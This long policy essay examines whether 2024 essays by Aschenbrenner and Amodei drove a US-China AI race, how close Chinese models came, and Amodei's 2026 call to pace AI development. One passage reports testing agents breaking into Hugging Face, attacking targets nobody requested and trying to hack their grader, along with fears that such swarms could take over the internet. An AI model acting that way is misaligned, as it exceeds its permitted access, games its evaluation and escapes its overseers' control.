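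The administration's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for the government to remove regulatory barriers, approve data centres and other infrastructure faster, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon.

This was mostly a race for technological and commercial advantage. Sacks said that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Nearly all of Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying depends on that idea.

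The two kinds of race can lead to opposite policies. If AGI is close and the first country to build it will dominate the others, it makes sense to keep advanced chips out of China, as Amodei wants. If the race is for market share, selling chips to China may look like a way to win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls "misguided", and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them.

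Wang supported a race for military AI but opposed a race to superintelligence. Two months after his advertisement, he joined Hendrycks and Schmidt in rejecting a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. These positions are consistent, because a country can want better military AI than its rival without wanting to build something that its rival would bomb.

Companies also cited the race with China to oppose safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its suggestions to the administration for the Action Plan, and cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data. In August 2025 Andreessen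 Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people could get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

| Policy | Date | Kind of race | Could the essays have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Pentagon requests for AI | 2021–2024 | General military advantage | No, the rise began years earlier |
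| Broad controls on advanced chips | October 2022 | General advantage, with some concern about AGI | No, they came first |
| USCC's Manhattan Project proposal | November 2024 | AGI or superintelligence | Aschenbrenner's possibly, Amodei's probably not |
| End of Biden's AI order | January 2025 | General advantage | Little sign of it |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Worldwide use of American technology | Probably not, since key advisers rejected the idea of imminent AGI |

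### What became of the proposal

The commission's language spread further than its proposal. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman wrote that the Manhattan Project view was gaining influence but had not yet significantly affected American military or industrial policy. In February 2025 the commission was still trying to persuade lawmakers, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, which interviewed commission members Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken. Axios found broad support in both parties for beating China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much AI regulation. The federal measures that Transformer describes up to the spring of 2026 do not include a government programme to build AGI.

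This shouldn't reassure safety advocates much. A government that doesn't believe in imminent AGI can still help private companies build it, by speeding up the construction of their data centres and discouraging laws that might restrain them. In one respect that is worse than Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wanted somebody in charge who could order a delay.

### The argument over who was to blame

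Safety advocates were upset by the commission's proposal, and some of them blamed their own movement. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one person wrote that they had spent all day crying about it. They thought an arms race was about the least safe approach, "and we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay.

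Another commenter asked how the movement could be responsible for what Aschenbrenner chose to write about China, when most effective altruists opposed anything that might start a war between great powers. The reply was that he probably wouldn't have written the essay without the movement's ideas and mentors. The second commenter accepted this but didn't think it made the whole community guilty, since Aschenbrenner's mentors had presumably not hoped for an arms race. The commenter added that nobody would have built the atomic bomb without the physicists of the 1930s either, and that it's uncertain whether better ethical norms among them would have prevented it.

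A harsher critic called the outcome predictable. The AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, the critic said, so naturally some of them ignored the warnings and decided to build it first. Someone replied that the claim seemed to be true and asked whether safety advocates should lie about it. This person added that many advocates had kept quiet about how powerful AI might become, and doubted that their silence had helped, since people could increasingly see it for themselves.

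The critic is right that the warning and the temptation come from the same fact, but that doesn't make talking about superintelligence and telling a government to race for it equally blameworthy. Bensinger told Washington that superintelligence was near and asked it to ban the technology. Aschenbrenner added a recommendation to race China, which others who believed in the danger had rejected.

Commenters then argued about export controls, which many of the movement's policy specialists supported. One called the controls a declaration of hostility and said nobody who wanted to prevent an arms race could have picked a worse policy. The controls push the two economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from a race. Another commenter wouldn't go that far but had always thought the controls would make a race more likely. Seeing people celebrate them as a triumph of effective altruist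 policy work had made this commenter doubt whether such work would do more good than harm.

The movement's link to export controls is easier to document than its link to the commission, because people and institutions with ties to the movement helped design or promote the controls. It is harder to say whether the controls made a race more likely. The USCC found that they had undercut China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, but had also spurred its domestic industry to develop faster and spend more.

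Not everyone on the forum disliked the commission's idea. One commenter thought that, leaving aside the risks of AI, which the others were arguing about, the American government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognised that AGI was possible.

### How strong the evidence of influence is

There is only modest evidence that "Situational Awareness" reached people near power. By late November 2024 it had been shared on Twitter by Ivanka Trump, who was the daughter of the incoming president but held no government post. A commenter in the forum thread suggested that this might turn out to be a more significant moment. Futerman's political contacts, whom he didn't name, had also worried about the essay's effect. Katzke and Futerman cite both essays, the commission and a newspaper article that Altman published in July 2024 as examples of the same view, but the appearance of similar views in the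 same year doesn't show that one caused another.

None of these sources identifies an official who made a decision because of either essay, or who cited one when defending a decision. This is weak evidence that the essays had no influence, since officials rarely explain where they got an idea, and an essay can make a position respectable without anybody quoting it. But the commission's proposal is the only policy here that closely resembles Aschenbrenner's and came after his essay, and Congress has not been shown to have acted on it. Testimony from Helberg, Kuiken or the staff who drafted the recommendation could change this assessment.

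For now, it is plausible that Aschenbrenner made the commission's proposal more likely, but there is very little reason to think that Amodei did. There is only weak evidence that the essays caused any policy the government adopted. Most of those policies either predated the essays or rested on a different idea of the race, and the industry had been giving Washington reasons to fear China for years before the essays appeared.

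## What China did, and whether it was racing

There is little evidence that the two essays changed American policy, but both rest on a claim about Beijing that can be partly tested against two years of events. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to notice AGI on its own, as AI revenue grew rapidly and American companies began building trillion-dollar clusters, and then to make an all-out effort. Tegmark and Futerman expected China to race if America did.

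In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, Richard Hanania doubted that China would make AGI a priority without cues from America. He assumed that some Chinese officials wanted to treat AI as a security matter and that ministries would publish the usual reports about it, but he thought the government might well hold AI back through regulation, as it had done with biotechnology. In 2010, for example, the physicist Steve Hsu could not get permission to sequence the genomes of very intelligent Chinese children, even though their parents had agreed.

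The forum post *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* accuses Aschenbrenner of crudely treating the Chinese Communist Party like the Soviet Union. Its author, who claims no special expertise, thinks China cares about its own security and about territory such as Taiwan, and wants global dominance only as far as its safety requires. But a government that only wants to be safe might still race if it thought America was about to build superintelligence.

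Aschenbrenner would be proved right only if China had good models and its government were trying to build superintelligence for its own reasons. If the government were only reacting to America, America might prevent the race by not starting it.

### How far behind Chinese models were

Chinese companies did catch up a good deal. In a footnote to "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner noted that a leading Chinese model had reached roughly GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which means programming what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the release. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis then ranked K3 third in the world on its index of general ability. By mid-September K3 had fallen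 to ninth because American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

K3 was also weaker in hacking, which is more relevant to military power than web design is. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing bodies, found it significantly below the best models.

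The most detailed public comparison is of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026), the American body, tested that April on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro almost matched the leading American model, GPT-5.5, in mathematics, and scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on difficult science questions. It did much worse on tests that its makers could not have seen, scoring 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, and 46 percent to 79 on abstract puzzles.

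On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI thought V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's figure on one of the public tests.

Other estimates use different models and tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute looked at V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, measures only hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives a more recent estimate, from late 2026, after Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad.

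| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Leading Chinese models, late 2026 | Up to 9 months, from an earlier 3–6 |

Sources disagreed about whether the gap was growing. CAISI's data showed it widening. The Decoder replied in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that the gap had stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis' index, and it suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. The British institute thought the gap was shrinking. In October the state-run China Daily put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). However, a gap of a few points on a test may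 take many months to close.

A lag this short is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted a lead of about two years, to leave room for a six-month stop. With an eight-month lead, that stop would leave America two months ahead, which he considered no margin at all, and with a four-month lead it would leave America behind. These estimates cover only released models, so either country may have better ones in private. But if they are roughly right, America in 2026 did not have the long lead that was supposed to allow time for safety, even though it had been restricting chip sales to China for nearly four years.

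### Chips, power and theft

Aschenbrenner thought China could afford to use worse chips. By his figures, manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 percent of what Nvidia charges for an AI chip, and chips are 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. If Chinese factories spent three times as much to make an equivalent chip, the extra cost would be less than 40 percent of Nvidia's price. That would add less than a quarter to the cost of the data centre, an increase a determined government could easily afford.

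Money was only part of the problem. When DeepSeek turned to Huawei's chips, it reportedly had trouble with unstable performance, slow connections between chips, and limitations in Huawei's software, according to USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026). Late in 2026 it was still moving its code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged that the quality of Chinese production was in dispute, and had called the number of chips China could make a critical open question. He was right that China would make usable chips, but his suggestion that it might have ample computing power within a few years looks too optimistic so far.

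He also expected electric power, rather than chips, to limit the largest clusters, which would favour China. So far, though, Chinese companies have been short of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for them to match American companies in computing power. Some Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules, the maker of GLM reportedly delayed releases. Power may still become the main limit once somebody tries to build a trillion-dollar cluster.

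The forecast about theft is the hardest to judge. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal the weights of an American model or the algorithms behind it. American companies have complained most about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar reports. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. Brookings thinks distillation probably explains only part of that progress, since Chinese companies have also published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

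The guards, vetting and isolated computers that Aschenbrenner wanted can protect a model's weights, but they don't prevent distillation, because a laboratory that sells access to its model has to let customers see the answers. Distillation also requires someone else to have built a better model first, so it seems more useful for keeping up than for overtaking.

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) reviews the essay's forecasts and gives Aschenbrenner credit for most of his specific claims about China, including those on chips, power and espionage. Anthropic's model Claude did the grading from web searches, and Google's Gemini checked it. When a reader objected that there was no arms race, Claude cited $2.5 billion of chip smuggling and a January 2026 conviction for stealing Google's AI chip secrets. Neither is much evidence for the forecast. Aschenbrenner's essay already mentions the indictment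 of a Chinese national at Google over chip designs, and if that is the same case, the theft happened before he made his prediction. Smuggling on that scale would show that Chinese buyers badly wanted the chips, but they could have wanted them for ordinary business.

None of this is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. One commenter on the review pointed out that we might not expect to know about a theft yet, because successful spies don't announce what they took. The security warning could therefore be entirely right, but it would be wrong to count it as a forecast that has come true.

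*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting open models to fade as the best algorithms became secret. Chinese companies instead released many of their strongest models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The companies hope to win users and then sell them related services. The government has encouraged this. In his 2026 report to the legislature, Premier Li Qiang praised China's open-source models and promised to support them. That would be a strange policy for a government that believed a few months' lead in AI would decide who ruled the world, because the Americans can download the models too.

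### What the Chinese government was aiming at

In March 2026 the Chinese legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all thirty of the plan's references to AI. One calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Most of the others concern the use of AI in factories, science and services, and the chips, data and software needed for that. They largely continue the "AI+" policy the government published in August 2025.

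The plan may not mention AGI at all, because the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which doesn't imply a machine that equals people at everything. A reader commenting on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* said that Chinese plans had used the phrase since 2017. The post found the sentence worrying, but noted that it took up less than half a line in a 140-page document, and supposed that the planners did not really understand what AGI would mean. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads the word "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts whether scaling up current methods is the only route, and perhaps doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

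Other specialists also thought the government cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about being first to AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* said the plan favoured broad deployment over frontier research alone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. Six months earlier, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had argued that the race to AGI was a misleading story and that American companies were the ones pursuing superintelligence.

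Some Chinese executives are pursuing AGI too. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about it. They lead two of the most important AI companies in China, and those companies can pursue AGI even if the government mainly wants better factories.

The government is also ambitious about technology in general. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes this as part of a bid to lead the world in AI, quantum technology and other fields. According to Janes, the defence publisher, the plan also directs the armed forces towards what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous systems. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike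 any other general-purpose technology, and describes its embrace of AI as "all-in".

The government has also promised a state-backed venture fund of one trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion, for AI, robotics and other new technologies, according to Gruzer (2026) in *Evaluating China’s AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*. The four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone. The comparison between a public fund and private investment is rough, but China doesn't appear to be outspending America. Z.ai, whose models compete with the best American ones, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026) in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

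The strongest evidence against an all-out race is that the Chinese government limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chip industry. The United States had relaxed its export controls to allow the sales, and the H200 was better than the chips Chinese companies could easily get at home. One commenter on Harris's review concluded that the Chinese government was treating AI chips as a normal industry, in which building up Huawei mattered more than reaching AGI soon. If Chinese leaders thought that the next two or three years would settle the balance of power for good, they would surely have taken the chips.

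China's leaders may still expect a long contest. A government that foresees twenty years of rivalry, and fears that America will cut off its supplies again, has good reason to accept slower progress now for the sake of its own industry. The import limits are therefore strong evidence that Beijing did not share Aschenbrenner's timeline, but they barely weaken the case that it saw America as a rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into computing power, models and applications. Chinese policy was clearly competitive in all three, but there is no public sign that the state had organised itself to build superintelligence first.

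Harris's review nevertheless lists the party's "waking up" among the forecasts that Aschenbrenner got right. That seems too generous, because the central forecast was an all-out effort. The commenter who wrote about the H200 agreed that Chinese companies had become far more competitive since 2024, but saw little or no sign of a Chinese push to scale up AI as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that his conditions have not all been met, since nobody has finished a trillion-dollar cluster. He could also say that a serious programme would be secret. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a project of that size is hard to hide, and that China would give up a lot by turning away good chips to disguise one.

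### What Chinese officials said about safety

Tegmark had claimed that Chinese leaders were, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western ones. The official documents of 2026 only partly support him. The Five-Year Plan has more on AI safety than the previous one. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which follows remarks by Xi Jinping in April 2025. But the only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and it gives much more attention to jobs.

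Individual officials and delegates went further. The minister of industry, Li Lecheng, said that AI must remain under people's control. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on the government's main advisory body, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wanted regular drills for AI emergencies and international cooperation on problems such as cybercrime. Loss of control is therefore a respectable subject in Chinese politics, but these remarks aren't evidence that anyone in power would give up much to prevent it. Li was also responsible for getting more companies to use AI.

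The plan repeats China's preference for governing AI through broad multilateral agreements and for helping poorer countries develop their own AI. Those preferences fit badly with the two-country council in MIRI's proposed treaty, and even worse with Amodei's entente.

### Chinese readers of Western warnings

If the essays provoked China, Chinese writing about them should show some trace of it. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays. Thirteen of the sources discuss "Situational Awareness". Those thirteen probably reached several hundred thousand people in total, and some came out about a year after the essay, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's investment fund drew attention to him.

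Across the four essays, 85 percent of the sources summarised the argument without taking a side. State-affiliated bodies discussed the other three essays a little, but the study found none that discussed "Situational Awareness". It also doesn't report any Chinese official citing or answering Aschenbrenner.

Chinese writers often left out the competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The study's separate figures for two of the essays imply that roughly half of the 19 articles on "Situational Awareness" and *Superintelligence Strategy* did. Many Chinese readers learned that an OpenAI insider expected superintelligence soon, but may therefore not have known that he wanted the United States to get it before China.

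The study did not cover "Machines of Loving Grace", so the Chinese reception of the entente remains unclear. It did cover Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat. One popular account described him as "gentle and elegant". A financial news service published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the party. The essays were freely available in China, and some writers discussed the rivalry openly, so the cuts probably came from cautious writers and editors rather than government orders.

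*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier study of how Chinese media covered that forecast of a race to superintelligence, suggests watching for changes in this censorship, because a sudden tightening might mean that China's leaders had begun to take superintelligence seriously. By that measure, they had not done so by May 2026.

Futerman and Hanania could object that newspapers are a poor guide to the influence of "Situational Awareness" in China. On Hanania's theory, Chinese officials would be copying American ones, whether or not anyone in China had read Aschenbrenner. Foreign ideas can also enter Chinese policy with little publicity. AI Frontiers cites research by Matt Sheehan on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulations. If "Situational Awareness" reached Beijing that way,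 there would be few traces of it, and officials might have learned from it about loss of control as well as about power.

### Other causes of what China did

American export controls, which came before the essays, explain a lot of Chinese behaviour even if the essays had no influence. The controls gave Beijing an obvious reason to want its own chips and Chinese companies a reason to do more with less computing power. Commercial rivalry explains the frequent releases and low prices. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 also drew attention to advanced AI inside China. According to the AI Frontiers study, that success may partly explain why later Western essays found more readers there than Aschenbrenner's did.

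The Trump administration's talk of a race for global dominance is a better test of Hanania's theory, because Chinese officials almost certainly noticed it. Eight months after the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, China's own plan still mentioned AGI in only one cautious phrase, which is mildly reassuring. But the Americans were mostly talking about markets and technology, and Congress never created the Manhattan Project that its commission had asked for, so we don't know whether China would respond to one with its own.

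The record counts against the claim that China was already racing to AGI, which the commissioner Jacob Helberg made in 2024. It is much less useful for predicting what Beijing would do if American companies came visibly close to superintelligence. If China's leaders were in a hurry to build AGI, one early sign would be that they stopped turning away foreign chips.

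## From race to pacing: whether insider urgency helped the case for restraint

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had proposed the entente in "Machines of Loving Grace", asked the AI industry to slow down. By the end of November his company had postponed training its next model. Someone who liked the two 2024 essays could see this as a benefit of letting insiders say loudly how close and how powerful AI was. A critic could reply that Amodei was trying to slow a race he had encouraged and still wanted to win.

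### Amodei between the entente and the slowdown

In January 2025 Amodei was not asking anyone in America to slow down. DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects, at lower cost, which might have suggested that restricting chip sales to China had failed. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* concluded that DeepSeek's progress made the restrictions "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". This is a little too convenient, since a weak Chinese model would presumably have counted in favor of the controls too, as a sign that they were working. But the argument has some merit, because a better algorithm is most useful to whoever has the most chips to run it on.

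A year later, in "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. He described a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and wanted a battle plan to get through it. But he also criticized the people who had been most alarmed. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top, using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

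In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought some of this was a straw man. He agreed with Amodei about export controls but did not believe that such an aggressively adversarial picture of China would lead to good outcomes. Amodei ended by saying that others would go ahead regardless, which Mowshowitz read as a commitment to racing. If the technology is inevitable, the main question left is who builds it, and Aschenbrenner had reasoned in much the same way.

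The next month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public list of safety commitments, until a new version took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

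This is probably the clearest case of a race weakening a promise of restraint. Aschenbrenner had argued that a lead would make a pause possible, and Anthropic had now put in writing what happens without one. This is good evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety commitment. But the competitor could be OpenAI or Google as easily as DeepSeek, so the change does little to show that talk about China was the cause.

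In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, America has tightened its chip controls, disrupted Chinese distillation and kept its advantage in computing power, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, America has done none of this, Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments set the rules. Anthropic wrote that it supported talking to China about safety as far as possible, and that such talks were most likely to succeed in the first scenario.

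In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei now supported binding regulation at home, but he still wanted an entente abroad. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, this would be a coalition of democracies that shared supply chains and denied them to adversaries.

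The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objected that the dangers would not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with the help of an AI model threatens people whatever government they live under, and a system that has escaped control endangers members and non-members alike. Amodei left universal participation for later, whereas the institute thought global risks required global rules. Amodei wanted his coalition to prevent both accidents and Chinese domination, and the objection is much stronger against the first purpose than the second.

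### What changed in September 2026

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted widely shared warnings about the speed of AI development. Four days after those posts, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the letter's phrase as the name for his goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

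Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought a more capable but no better aligned swarm could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

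The plan had three steps, none of which involved halting training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law or similar obstacles got in the way. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

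Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when Tegmark's institute called for one. He thought it made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

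That is a fair point about laboratory research, but it doesn't apply to other work people could have done in that time. Governments could have spent three years learning to track chips or agreeing on what inspectors may see, and neither requires experiments on a capable model. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about Aschenbrenner.

Amodei's view of China changed much less. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He still wanted America not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that Amodei wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's use of data centres in other countries. But he now wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation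 with China", whereas in 2024 he had offered China little except the chance to join the winning side.

| | What he wanted done about the speed of AI | What he wanted done about China |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Democracies scale up quickly | Block its access to chips, gain military superiority, then offer to share the benefits |
| **January 2025** | Democracies stay in front | Keep and strengthen the chip controls |
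| **January 2026** | Manage the risks, since others will go ahead anyway | Keep the chip controls |
| **June 2026** | Binding safety regulation | Exclude it from a coalition's supply chains and tighten the chip controls |
| **September 2026** | Slow the improvement of the most capable models | Keep the chip controls and negotiate over safety |

### Whether the lead is long enough

Amodei said that a coordinated slowdown would not cost the United States its lead, but that would be hard to arrange given his own figures. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he wrote in November that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States reached some critical level of ability one or two years later than it otherwise would, and China did not slow down, China would get there at the same time or up to eighteen months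 earlier.

So the extra year or two depends on slowing China as well, either by agreement or by cutting off its supply of chips. Chinese companies might slow down a little anyway, since some of them learn from American models. In early 2025 Amodei had told Schneider that America might use six months of a two-year lead for safety. By late 2026 he wanted at least a year, and the lead was a year at most. The plan therefore depends heavily on the third step, which he expected to be among the hardest.

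He seems to have seen the problem. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, as Reuters' Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his position that a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies. Taken literally, that condition gives China a veto over any slowdown.

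### Trump's refusal and Beijing's

Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day, citing the race with China. He said that America was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Chen reported. The day after that, he called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS. Two weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

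Others took the same line. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought that Trump's instincts were right.

Blaming this on the 2024 essays would go too far, because Washington had already been hearing for years that it must beat China. But Amodei had made Trump's reply easier. Anyone who believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but doesn't believe the part about swarms of agents, has a strong reason to oppose a slowdown. Readers could take only the call to race from his essay, as they could from "Situational Awareness", even though his argued for the opposite.

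Amodei might have been able to win support for restraint from people who would never listen to Tegmark. He told CBS, with a laugh, that he had "a hawkish position on China", so he is hard to dismiss as naive about Beijing. Shultz (2026), who reports the remark in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, thought Amodei was agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. Amodei's hawkishness gained him nothing with the president.

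Insider urgency did some harm in Beijing, or at least provided an excuse. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper also used the safety argument, claiming that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. It thus professed to accept the danger while objecting to China's exclusion. But a state tabloid has every reason to make that argument, and it doesn't show what Chinese leaders would give up.

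In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that America could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He asked which abilities the lead was in, how large it had to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asked how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted, and why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Tegmark had raised that last question about the entente in 2024. It was more awkward in 2026 because Amodei himself was now writing that nobody should count on controlling the next swarm.

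### What hostile language costs

In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, freelance policy adviser Falcucci argued that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and then expect it to negotiate. He was just as worried about Western voters, citing a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats.

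That would be direct evidence for Futerman's charge that talk of a race makes it harder to win support for restraint. But Falcucci doesn't name the study or say how large the effect was, and he acknowledges that it concerned the public rather than the leaders who make the decisions. A good test would give some people a warning about AI framed around China and others the same warning framed around everybody's survival, then ask both groups about a treaty. Without results from a test like that, the claim is only plausible.

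Falcucci allowed that Amodei might be right about export controls but objected to putting them at the front of a proposal for partnership. He preferred to talk about what both countries stood to lose, as negotiators did in the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei had also mentioned. The precedent supports both of them. America restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during those talks, so controls and negotiations can coexist. But the Soviets had roughly caught up in missiles by then, and nobody was asking them to accept a permanent disadvantage.

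Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse exactly this. He thinks America has to offer a mutual deal and should use the threat of throttling China to get one. That would make the controls something to bargain with, but Amodei wants to keep them in place while pursuing coordination, so he appears to be withholding his best bargaining chip. He could answer that without the controls America would have no lead, and so no time to spend on safety. Both points may be true, in which case getting a deal would require America to give up the controls that make it safe to wait for one.

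### The dialogue that followed

China agreed to talks anyway. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, following Trump's summit with Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

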